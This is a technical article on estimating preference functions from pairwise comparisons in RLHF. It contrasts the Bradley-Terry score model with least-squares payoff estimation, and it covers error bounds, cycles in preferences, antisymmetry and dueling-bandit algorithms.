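# Estimating payoff functions from pairwise preferences: least squares over general function classes and the limits of the Bradley-Terry model

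## Pairwise comparisons, scores and payoffs

A pairwise comparison records which of two items a judge prefers. Psychologists have analysed such judgements since the 1920s and food scientists since the 1950s. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now collect them in bulk. A person or another AI model reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The developer uses these choices to estimate a function that predicts preferences, then trains the language model to write responses that do well according to that function.

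The usual approach gives each response a score and predicts the preference between two responses from the difference in their scores alone. The alternative is to estimate a payoff for each pair of responses directly, without assuming that the preferences fit a ranking. Scores are simpler, but payoffs can represent patterns of preference that no set of scores can.

### Collecting the labels

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives a typical example of a pairwise comparison. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say only that they were busy. The labeller picks the apology, and the comparison is added to the dataset as one entry.

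The standard procedure for using such entries is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes three steps. Contractors first write good answers to prompts, and the developer trains a language model to imitate them. Contractors then compare outputs of the model, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version.

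About 40 contractors did the labelling for that project. To save time, each ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Those pairs are not independent, and when the researchers shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Pairs from the same ranking are also always consistent with one another, so any cycle in such data, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, has to come from differences between rankings.

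Studies collect pairwise comparisons in different formats. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, each lasting one to two seconds. The contractors could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded declined pairs from the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

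### Why compare instead of rate

People use a five-point scale differently, so ratings can be less informative than they look. In a study of expert aesthetic judgement, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings agreed more closely with the group consensus, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Some personal habits remained in the pairwise labels, since some annotators never called a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases.

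AI judges show a larger gap between direct comparison and separate scoring. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two models judge six candidate answers in each of 300 situations. The judges' assessments of each candidate's relative quality correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers directly with a reference answer and at 0.36 when they scored answers separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judge calls per candidate with separate scoring and 1.6 with direct comparison. Direct comparison also matched the human majority somewhat more often (0.73 against 0.63 to 0.69), which matters more than agreement between the judges because they can agree and both be wrong.

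Pairwise comparisons have drawbacks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a comparison carries little information per label, which makes it easier for a reward model to reward the wrong feature of a response. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that putting two responses side by side magnifies small differences of tone and style, and brings out biases towards longer answers or towards a position on the screen. Although comparison fixes the problem of the scale, it does little to help a labeller who cannot tell which answer is right. A labeller who does not know a programming language's syntax, for example, may fall back on style, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes, and the same can happen with an answer full of factual statements.

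Labels also vary between people and over time. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of them. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect, so a label is better treated as a random draw than as a fact about the two responses.

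### Win probabilities, payoffs and a game

For a prompt x and two responses a and b, the win probability P(x,a,b) is the chance that a randomly drawn labeller prefers a to b. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it the same way in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The win probability reflects both disagreement between people and day-to-day changes in one person's preference, and a single label cannot separate the two.

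One of the two responses has to win, if ties count half for each side and the order of presentation makes no difference, so P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a) = 1. It is often handier to centre the scale on zero. The payoff function does this:

g(x,a,b) = 2P(x,a,b) − 1.

It runs from −1, when b always wins, to 1, when a always wins, and equals 0 for an even match. It is also the average of a label that takes the value +1 when a wins and −1 when b wins, because P·(+1) + (1 − P)·(−1) = 2P − 1. Substituting P(x,a,b) = 1 − P(x,b,a) into the definition gives

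g(x,a,b) = 1 − 2P(x,b,a) = −g(x,b,a).

This property, antisymmetry, means that swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the payoff. A response compared with itself therefore has payoff 0.

Antisymmetry also turns a table of preferences into a game. Suppose two players each submit a response to the same prompt, a labeller picks one, and the loser gives the winner a point. The player who submitted a gains g(x,a,b) on average, and the player who submitted b gains g(x,b,a). By antisymmetry these gains add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. Both gains come from the same function, with the player's own response in first place, so neither player has a built-in advantage.

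This reading comes from research on "dueling bandits", learning problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) collects the payoffs in an antisymmetric matrix with entries between −1 and 1 and applies John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games to it. The theory guarantees a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no other response beats on average. In language-model training, this is called a Nash policy. Other work, such as that of Munos and colleagues, keeps the raw probabilities, so the two players' gains add up to 1 instead of 0. Rescaling each probability P to 2P − 1 makes the gains add up to 0 without changing which strategies are best.

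### Scores and the Bradley-Terry model

A score, or reward, r(x,a) is a single number for one response, assigned without reference to any opponent. To get from scores to comparisons one needs a rule, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x,a,b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. In terms of payoffs, the model is g = tanh(d/2), where d is the difference in scores. The predictions depend only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every response's score for a given prompt does not change them.

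In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer shown the same pair twice may answer differently. He supposed that the perceived quality of an item fluctuates around a fixed point on a mental scale, and defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The proportion of judgements favouring one item then determines the distance between the two. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the logistic version of this model at about the same time, while working on chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it became known as the Bradley-Terry model.

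Bradley came to the problem from sensory testing. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that tasters judge more easily when they face few samples at a time and their senses do not tire. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets. The first taster preferred the second and third diets (seven wins each, against one for the first diet), while the second taster leaned towards the first diet, with seven wins out of ten. Pooling their results made the diets look nearly alike, so averaging over judges who disagree was an issue for the model from the start.

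In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which says that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many further derivations. They also note that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry versions usually give very similar fits in practice. Among the derivations, I. J. Good's from 1955 is the most useful for seeing what the model commits one to. It says that odds multiply along a chain:

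odds(a over c) = odds(a over b) × odds(b over c).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a beats b at odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a must beat c at 6 to 1. This strong assumption is why the model needs so few parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that, for n responses, a full table of win probabilities has n(n−1)/2 free entries, while a Bradley-Terry model has n − 1 free parameters. With ten responses, that is 45 numbers compared with 9.

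RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model almost unchanged. Christiano and colleagues replaced the list of scores with a neural network that computes a score from a clip, and likened the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The InstructGPT reward model applied the Bradley-Terry rule to text, and its training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)) over all labelled pairs. Unlike a list of scores, such a network can score responses that no labeller has seen.

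### Transitivity and cycles

Preferences are transitive if, whenever a wins at least half the time against b and b wins at least half the time against c, a also wins at least half the time against c. Bradley-Terry preferences are always transitive, and in such cases a also beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. A cycle is a violation of transitivity in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a, as in rock-paper-scissors.

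Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt.

| Pair | Win probability of the first | Payoff to the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| B against C | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| C against A | 0.55 | 0.1 |

All three payoffs are positive, so the table contains a cycle. No scores can reproduce it, since they would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. By Good's rule, a Bradley-Terry model that matched both would have A beating C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, whereas in the table A beats C 45% of the time.

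Labellers can produce such a table even if each of them has a consistent ranking. Suppose 40% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them C, A, B, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them A, C, B. Then A beats B with 40 + 35 + 5 = 80% of them, B beats C with 40 + 20 = 60%, and C beats A with 35 + 20 = 55%, which matches the table. Munos and colleagues make the general point that a population's preferences can be non-transitive even when each individual's are transitive. How often real comparison data contain cycles is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

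### The estimation task

The data are triples (x,a,b), each with a label y that is +1 if a won and −1 if b won, so the payoffs in the table have to be estimated. The average of y for a given triple is g(x,a,b), but a single label is a noisy estimate of it, with variance 1 − g². It takes about eight labels to put A's payoff of 0.6 against B two standard errors away from zero, and about 400 to do the same for C's payoff of 0.1 against A.

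No developer collects 400 labels on every pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a dataset built to study how opinions vary on the same item, gathered 25 ratings for each response in its rating task. With 25 comparisons of C with A, the standard error would be 0.2, twice the payoff in question. A trained model also produces responses that appear in no dataset. The estimate therefore has to use labels from other prompts and pairs, which means choosing a function from a restricted set in the hope that what holds for the labelled pairs also holds for other pairs.

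Two decisions remain. The first is whether to allow only functions built from score differences, as in Bradley-Terry, or any antisymmetric function of the pair that, say, a given neural network can compute. The second is which loss, or measure of misfit, to minimise. Logistic regression uses the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. Least squares uses the squared difference between the label and the predicted payoff.

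The choice of structure and the choice of loss are independent, although contrasting "Bradley-Terry" with "least squares" suggests otherwise. Munos and colleagues fit an unrestricted pairwise model with the log loss, and one could equally fit scores by least squares. For the three responses above, the structure determines whether the model can produce the correct payoffs. A score model cannot produce payoffs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 under either loss, however many labels it is trained on.

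## Estimating a payoff function by least squares

A least-squares fit over functions of the whole pair can produce these payoffs, because nothing in it requires them to come from a ranking. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the labels y of +1 and −1 described above, and code a tie as 0.
2. Choose a function class G, a set of candidate antisymmetric functions h(x,a,b) with values between −1 and 1.
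3. Find the function ĝ in G with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(h(x,a,b) − y)², over the n labelled comparisons.

In the simplest function class, each pair of responses has its own free parameter, and the least-squares estimate for a pair is the average of its labels. Suppose A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and C wins 55 of 100 with A. The estimates are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so they preserve the cycle. They provide no information about pairs outside the data, so in practice G contains functions, such as neural networks, that compute a payoff from the text of the prompt and the two responses. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses this estimator, without the antisymmetry requirement, as the first stage of a method for learning policies from a fixed dataset.

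### Why squared error recovers the payoff

It may seem odd to estimate a number like 0.1 from labels that only take the values +1 and −1. It works because squared error is smallest at the mean. Write z for a triple (x,a,b) and insert the true payoff g between the prediction and the label:

(h − y)² = (h − g)² + 2(h − g)(g − y) + (g − y)².

Now average over the labels that different labellers would give to the same z. Since y averages to g, the middle term vanishes. The last term becomes the variance of the label. If there are no ties, y² is always 1 and the variance is 1 − g², which leaves

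expected squared loss at z = (h(z) − g(z))² + 1 − g(z)².

Ties reduce the variance, but with or without them, only the first term depends on h. Minimising the expected loss is therefore the same as minimising the squared distance from the true payoff, even though nobody observes that payoff directly.

The true payoff for A against B is 0.6. Predicting 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.16 when A wins, which happens 80% of the time, and 2.56 when A loses, for an average of 0.64. Predicting 1 gives an average of 0.80, and predicting 0 gives 1.00. These averages exceed 0.64 by 0.16 and 0.36, the squared differences between each prediction and the true payoff.

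The noise term also keeps the loss from falling very far. If the three pairs in the table appear equally often, the correct payoffs have an average loss of 0.863, while a function that treats every pair as even has a loss of 1. So when many comparisons are close, a training loss that stays near 1 does not indicate failure.

Minimising a loss other than squared error can give a different function. Without ties, the expected absolute error at z is 1 − h(z)g(z), which is smallest at h(z) = 1 whenever g(z) is positive. Minimising it would give a payoff of 1 for all three pairs in the table, losing the strength of each preference but not its direction.

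*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) states the identity for regression in general. The identity requires the labels to have the right mean but assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) relies on the same property to fit step-by-step rewards to a single noisy score for a whole sequence of actions.

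### An error bound for a finite class

The identity concerns the expected loss, but a developer sees only the loss on n labelled comparisons. A wrong function can fit those labels well by luck, and this is more likely to happen in a larger class. The argument below bounds the resulting error, assuming that G is finite and contains the true payoff function (realizability), and that the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution. Foster and Rakhlin give the proof for labels between 0 and 1, and the version below adapts it to labels of ±1.

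For a candidate h, define its excess loss on comparison i as

D_i(h) = (h(z_i) − y_i)² − (g(z_i) − y_i)².

By the identity above, the expected value of D_i(h) is R(h) = E[(h − g)²], the mean squared error of h. Factoring the difference of squares gives D_i(h) = (h − g)(h + g − 2y). The second factor is at most 4 in absolute value, so the variance of the excess loss is at most 16R(h). The excess loss therefore varies little when h is close to g, because the same noisy label enters both squared errors and mostly cancels.

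Bernstein's inequality makes use of this. It bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value, and the bound tightens when the variance is small. Write D̄(h) for the average excess loss over the data. The excess loss is never more than 8 away from its mean, so for any single candidate, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

R(h) − D̄(h) ≤ √(32·R(h)·log(1/δ′)/n) + 8·log(1/δ′)/(3n).

This is not yet enough, because the developer picks ĝ after seeing the data. A union bound deals with that. Allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/|G|, where |G| is the number of functions in the class. The chance that the inequality fails for any of them is then at most δ, and log(1/δ′) becomes L = log(|G|/δ). The square root is at most R(h)/2 + 16L/n, since √(uv) never exceeds (u + v)/2. Substituting and rearranging gives

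R(h) ≤ 2D̄(h) + 112L/(3n) for every h in G.

Finally, ĝ has the smallest training loss in a class that includes g, so D̄(ĝ) cannot be positive. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[(ĝ − g)²] ≤ (112/3)·log(|G|/δ)/n.

For a million functions, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, the natural logarithm of 20 million is 16.8, and the bound is 0.0126. Its square root, 0.112, bounds the root-mean-square error in the payoff. A payoff error is twice the error in the win probability, so the bound on the root-mean-square error in the win probability is 5.6 percentage points.

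| Functions in the class | Labels | Bound on mean squared error | Root-mean-square payoff error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 0.126 | 0.354 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 0.0126 | 0.112 |
| 1 billion | 50,000 | 0.0177 | 0.133 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 0.0031 | 0.056 |

The size of the class has little effect on the bound, since a thousand times more functions raises it by 41%. The number of labels has a much larger effect, but even with 50,000 labels the bound allows an error of 0.112. This is larger than C's payoff of 0.1 against A, so the bound would not show which of the two is preferred.

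Using the variance gives a tighter error bound than Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss. The bound is of order log|G|/n instead of √(log|G|/n). In the worked case, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean squared error by 0.106, more than eight times the variance-based bound.

The constant 112/3 comes from the proof and could be smaller. For labels of ±1, the average of (h + g − 2y)² at a given z is (h − g)² + 4(1 − g²), which never exceeds 16/3. Replacing 16 with 16/3 in the variance step lowers the constant from 112/3 to 16 and the bound in the worked case to 0.0054. Zhang and colleagues instead first bound the average squared error on the labelled triples themselves by 8·log(|G|/δ)/n, which is 0.0027 in the worked case. They then use a second Bernstein step to extend the bound to new draws from the same distribution.

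The assumptions deserve more attention than the constants. If no function in G equals g, least squares tends towards the function in G that is closest to g in mean square over the sampled pairs. If the training algorithm stops at a loss that is τ above the minimum, the bound grows by 2τ. Dependence between labels can raise the bound far more. When 50,000 pairs come from rankings of nine responses, as some did in the InstructGPT project, each ranking supplies 36 pairs, so there are only about 1,390 independent rankings. If we treat each ranking as one observation, the same proof gives a bound of 0.45. This is uninformative for data like the table, where predicting that every pair is evenly matched gives a mean squared error of 0.14. Real rankings probably carry more information than this worst case assumes.

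### Infinite classes and covering numbers

If G is the class of functions that a neural network can represent, G is infinite and so is log|G|. But many of those functions are nearly identical, and the proof does not need to treat them separately. An ε-cover of G is a finite set of functions such that every function in G is within ε of some member of the set at every input. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover.

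To use it, apply the finite-class argument to the cover and then account for the rounding. Replacing a function by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the squared loss on any comparison by at most 4ε, and changes the mean squared error by at most 4ε as well. Carrying both through the proof gives

E[(ĝ − g)²] ≤ (112/3)·log(N(ε)/δ)/n + 12ε.

A smaller ε shrinks the rounding term but enlarges the cover. With a sharper treatment of the rounding, the attainable mean squared error is about ε², where ε is chosen so that ε² equals log N(ε) divided by the number of observations. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) describes this classical balance.

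If payoffs are weighted sums of d features of the pair, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, the class can be covered by at most (1 + 2/ε)^d functions, so log N(ε) grows in proportion to d. With ε = 1/n, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.088 for 10 features and 0.86 for 100, and the second is too large to be useful. Ordinary least-squares theory for linear functions gives a much sharper bound of d/n on the expected error on the labelled pairs, or 0.002 for 100 features. The estimate can therefore be good even when the general bound is large.

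The gap is even wider for large neural networks. If the size of the class is counted from the network's weights, its logarithm is far larger than the number of labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object, in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that nobody can compute such bounds when the complexity of the class is unknown. Their own bounds avoid this problem but apply to scores fitted by logistic likelihood. For a network, the finite-class result is mainly useful for explaining why least squares works and how its error shrinks with data, while held-out comparisons are a better guide to the size of the error.

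### An average over the sampled pairs

Every bound so far limits the average error over the distribution that produced the comparisons, so the error on individual pairs can be much larger. With a mean squared error of 0.0126, a kind of pair that makes up 1% of the data could have a squared error of 1.26 if the error on all other pairs were zero. That is a payoff error of 1.12, enough to turn a true payoff of 0.6 into an estimate of −0.52.

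The loss does not constrain ĝ on pairs that never appear in the data. Suppose the data compare A with B and B with C but never C with A. Two functions that agree on the first two pairs have the same loss even if one assigns the third pair a payoff of 0.1 and the other assigns it −0.9. A good fit therefore does not show that the data cover the pairs that a trained policy will produce.

### Enforcing antisymmetry

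A network that reads a prompt and two responses will not usually be antisymmetric by itself. The remedy is to run it twice, with the responses in both orders, and subtract:

h(x,a,b) = [f(x,a,b) − f(x,b,a)]/2.

Swapping a and b flips the sign of h for any f, and h stays between −1 and 1 if f does. A network with unbounded output can use tanh(f(x,a,b) − f(x,b,a)) instead, because tanh is odd. Either version doubles the computation for each pair.

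Suppose an unconstrained network outputs 0.6 for A against B and −0.4 for B against A. The implied chance that A wins is 80% in one order and 70% in the other. Replacing f with its antisymmetric part, h(x,a,b) = [f(x,a,b) − f(x,b,a)]/2, changes the outputs to 0.5 and −0.5. If both orders are equally common in the data, this replacement cannot increase the mean squared error, because the error of f equals the error of h plus the average square of the symmetric part, [f(x,a,b) + f(x,b,a)]/2. If the true payoffs in the example are 0.6 and −0.6, the replacement reduces the mean squared error from 0.02 to 0.01.

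The choice matters most when a dataset stores each comparison as a "chosen" response followed by a "rejected" one. All labels are then +1, so an unconstrained function that outputs 1 for every input has zero training loss but has learned only that the winner comes first. Subtracting its output for the swapped pair after training gives 0 everywhere, so the subtraction has to be part of the model during training. The storage order does not affect the fit of an antisymmetric function, because its squared error is the same for (a,b) with label y as for (b,a) with label −y.

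Another option is to shuffle the order within each pair, or to enter every comparison twice, once in each order, with the sign of the label flipped in the second entry. This removes the shortcut, but it encourages antisymmetry without guaranteeing it. The duplicated entries contain no new information, so n in the error bound stays the same.

Labellers may also favour whichever response they see first. If the developer randomises the display order and records it, an antisymmetric fit estimates the payoff averaged over the two orders. Without randomisation, the bias can enter the estimate, and no constraint on the function will remove it.

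Symmetry errors in the estimate also affect the game that the payoffs define. If the estimate is too high by the same amount c for every ordered pair, each response appears to beat itself by c, and the player whose response is listed first seems to have an advantage. An algorithm searching for an unbeatable mixture of responses may then find none.

### Learning while choosing the pairs

A developer can also use the labels collected so far to choose which pairs to label next, but the comparisons are then no longer independent draws. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) gives a finite-class guarantee that still applies in this case. It requires only that the noise in each label averages to zero given the past. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every number of comparisons t, with log(|G|/δ) replaced by a term of order log(|G|t/δ). However, it covers only the pairs already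 labelled, and an algorithm choosing the next pair needs predictions for pairs not yet labelled.

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, start from an online regression oracle, an algorithm that predicts the payoff of each new triple before its label arrives. Its total squared loss is nearly as low as that of the best function in the class chosen in hindsight. The difference between the two totals, called the oracle's loss regret, is guaranteed to stay below a known limit Reg over T rounds, for any sequence of triples and labels.

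Realizability turns this guarantee about loss into one about estimation error. Let ŷ be the oracle's prediction in a given round. Since g is in the class, the best function in hindsight has a total loss no higher than that of g, so

Σ[(ŷ − y)² − (g − y)²] ≤ Reg.

Expanding the left side as before gives Σ(ŷ − g)² + 2Σ(ŷ − g)(g − y). The oracle fixes ŷ before the label arrives, so the second sum is zero on average, and the expected total squared error is at most Reg. This bound holds even if an adversary picks the triples. Saha and Krishnamurthy write the inequality without the expectation. Foster and Rakhlin note that a version holds with high probability, which generally requires an extra term of order log(1/δ).

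For a finite class, a suitable oracle is the exponential-weights algorithm, which predicts a weighted average of the functions. Each function's weight shrinks exponentially with its past squared loss. With labels of ±1, the algorithm's regret is at most 8·log|G| for any number of rounds. Following the function with the lowest past loss is riskier. Foster and Rakhlin construct a classification example with two constant predictors in which this rule errs in every round, while the better predictor errs in only half of them.

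The other half of the method is choosing which pairs to compare. In each round, a prompt arrives with K candidate responses, the algorithm picks two of them, and a labeller compares them. Saha and Krishnamurthy measure performance by best-response regret, the average payoff that the best opponent could earn against the algorithm's choices, added up over rounds. The opponent knows the true payoffs and the algorithm's probabilities, but not the outcome of its random draw. In the running table, an algorithm that always submits A loses 0.1 per round, because C beats A by that much. When preferences form a cycle, the algorithm must choose at random to bring the regret to zero.

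Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, proceeds as follows in each round:

1. Ask the oracle for a payoff for each pair with a before b in a fixed order, and fill in the rest of the K-by-K matrix by antisymmetry.
2. Find probabilities p such that, for every response i, the predicted payoff of i against a random draw from p, plus 2/(γp_i), is at most 5K/γ.
3. Draw both responses independently from p, collect the label and pass it to the oracle.

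The parameter γ controls exploration. The term 2/(γp_i) is large when p_i is small, so the algorithm can give a response a low probability only if it predicts that the response will clearly lose against the mixture. Every response that might be good therefore keeps a fair chance of being compared. The proof that probabilities satisfying the condition in step 2 always exist uses antisymmetry, which implies that a mixture played against itself has a payoff of zero. If all responses were evenly matched but every prediction were too high by more than 5K/γ, no probabilities would satisfy the condition.

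In each round, the regret is at most γ/4 times the expected squared error of the predictions, plus 5K/γ. Summing over T rounds gives γ·Reg/4 + 5KT/γ, and the best choice of γ yields

best-response regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg),

provided T is at least 4K·Reg. With three responses, a million functions and 50,000 rounds, Reg is about 111 and the bound comes to 0.18 per round. It falls with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds halve it.

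This answered a question that *Contextual Dueling Bandits* had left open in 2015. One of that paper's algorithms has regret of order √(KT·log(|Π|/δ)), where Π is the set of policies it competes with, but its time and memory grow linearly with |Π|. The two alternatives need time and space that grow only with log |Π|, but their regret bounds are weaker, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains. Saha and Krishnamurthy obtained the √T rate with computational overhead polynomial in K, given the regression oracle. The results are not fully comparable, because the earlier work relied on a different kind of oracle and did not assume realizability.

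This generality also has drawbacks. With a single prompt and no structure on the payoffs, the bound is of order √(K³T) up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of K worse than the best possible rate. The method also needs a short list of candidates because it queries K(K−1)/2 pairs per round. With a language model, it could choose among a few sampled responses but not among all possible texts.

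They left open whether an equally efficient algorithm exists without realizability, and they give an example of why the question is hard. Suppose a always beats b, a and c are even, and b beats c by a tiny margin ε. To find out how good c is, an algorithm must learn ε by submitting b repeatedly, even though a beats it every time. Proof techniques from ordinary bandits, where the learner sees the loss of a single action, run into this problem because they estimate the quality of every policy. In ordinary bandits, an oracle-based algorithm from 2014 achieves the √T rate without realizability when contexts (the counterpart of prompts) and losses are independent draws, as Foster and Rakhlin recount. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) achieves that rate, up to logarithmic factors, for arbitrary sequences of losses fixed in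 advance, improving on the T^(2/3) rate of earlier oracle-based methods. Its algorithm needs to sample extra contexts and does not handle pairwise comparisons.

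## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model, and how it differs from least squares

Developers fit most reward models as Bradley-Terry models by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This differs from a least-squares fit over pairwise payoffs in both model structure and loss function.

### The logistic fit

For each comparison i, let d_i be the winner's score minus the loser's. Maximising the likelihood means minimising the log loss, as in the InstructGPT reward model:

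Σ −log σ(d_i) = Σ log(1 + e^(−d_i)).

If r is a list of K numbers, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a language model with a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state into one number.

The slope of the loss in d is σ(d) − 1, so each label raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The slope has size 0.9 if the model gave the label a 10% chance, and 0.01 if it gave the label a 99% chance. When each response has its own score, the total gradient is zero when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

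Suppose A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and nobody has compared A with C. The best fit puts A ahead of B by log 4 = 1.39 and B ahead of C by log 1.5 = 0.41. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the fit, so analysts usually require the scores to sum to zero, which gives 1.06 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.73 for C. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to use this constraint because it minimises the variance of the estimates.

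If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model's scores for each prompt can all be shifted by a different arbitrary constant without changing the predicted preferences. A score of 5 for an answer about code and 2 for a recipe therefore does not mean that the answer about code is better.

### Structure and loss

Combining the two choices gives four estimators:

| | Log loss | Squared loss |
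|---|---|---|
| One score per response | Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood, as in the InstructGPT reward model | Scores that bring tanh(d/2) close to the ±1 labels |
| A free payoff per pair | The preference model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | The least-squares estimator described above |

Zeng and colleagues present combining free payoffs with log loss as a standard protocol. The protocol is to fit each pair's win probability by maximum likelihood and then look for a Nash policy. The loss only determines how the fit weighs errors against each other.

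When every pair has its own parameter, fitting one pair does not affect the fit of another. If a wins k of n comparisons with b, the log loss of a predicted win probability q is −k·log q − (n − k)·log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = k/n, the same win frequency that least squares returns, so log loss and squared loss both preserve the cycle in the running table. Both are proper losses, which *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* (2016) defines as losses whose expected value is smallest at the true probability.

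The two losses part ways when the class is too restricted to match every pair. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) gives the penalty for predicting q when the truth is p. Under squared loss it is (p − q)². Under log loss it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)) for q near p.

Log loss weights squared errors by 1/(p(1 − p)), whereas squared loss weights them equally. The weight is 4 for an even match, 6.25 at p = 0.8 and 101 at p = 0.99, so an error of one percentage point counts about 25 times as much on a near-certain pair as on an even one. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows that choosing a proper loss always amounts to choosing a weight function like this.

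For example, suppose a model scores responses only by their factual errors, subtracting θ points for each. Labellers prefer a response with one error fewer 60% of the time and a response with four errors fewer 99% of the time, and both kinds of pair are equally common. Matching the 60% rate requires θ = 0.41, and matching the 99% rate requires θ = 1.15. Minimizing log loss gives θ = 0.83, which predicts rates of 70% and 97%. Minimizing squared loss gives θ = 0.67, which predicts 66% and 93%. Squared loss therefore fits the one-error pairs better than log loss does, and the four-error pairs worse.

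The log-loss weights are well justified when the class contains the true function. A label coded as 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so log loss gives more weight to pairs whose labels are less noisy, which makes the best use of a large sample. This justification no longer holds when no function in the class is right. Log loss is also more sensitive to careless labels. If the model gives one response a 99.9% chance of being preferred and the labeller clicks on the other, the log loss is 6.9, ten times that of an even prediction, while the squared payoff error is 3.99, four times that of an even prediction.

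Log loss is also more practical for fitting scores. The slope of squared loss in d contains the slope of the logistic curve, σ'(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), as a factor. This factor is tiny when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, so a confidently wrong prediction gets almost no correction. Log loss has no such factor and is convex in the scores, so every minimum is global when fitting a list of scores.

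### What the scores buy

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, K − 1 numbers are enough to describe preferences among K responses, and labels on some pairs help estimate others. In the example above, the A–B and B–C labels alone give the 86% for A over C that follows from Good's rule. The variance of estimated log-odds is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)), and variances add along the chain, so the standard error of the A–C log-odds is 0.32. Those 200 labels estimate the A–C preference as precisely as 78 direct comparisons would. In the running table, however, they give the wrong winner.

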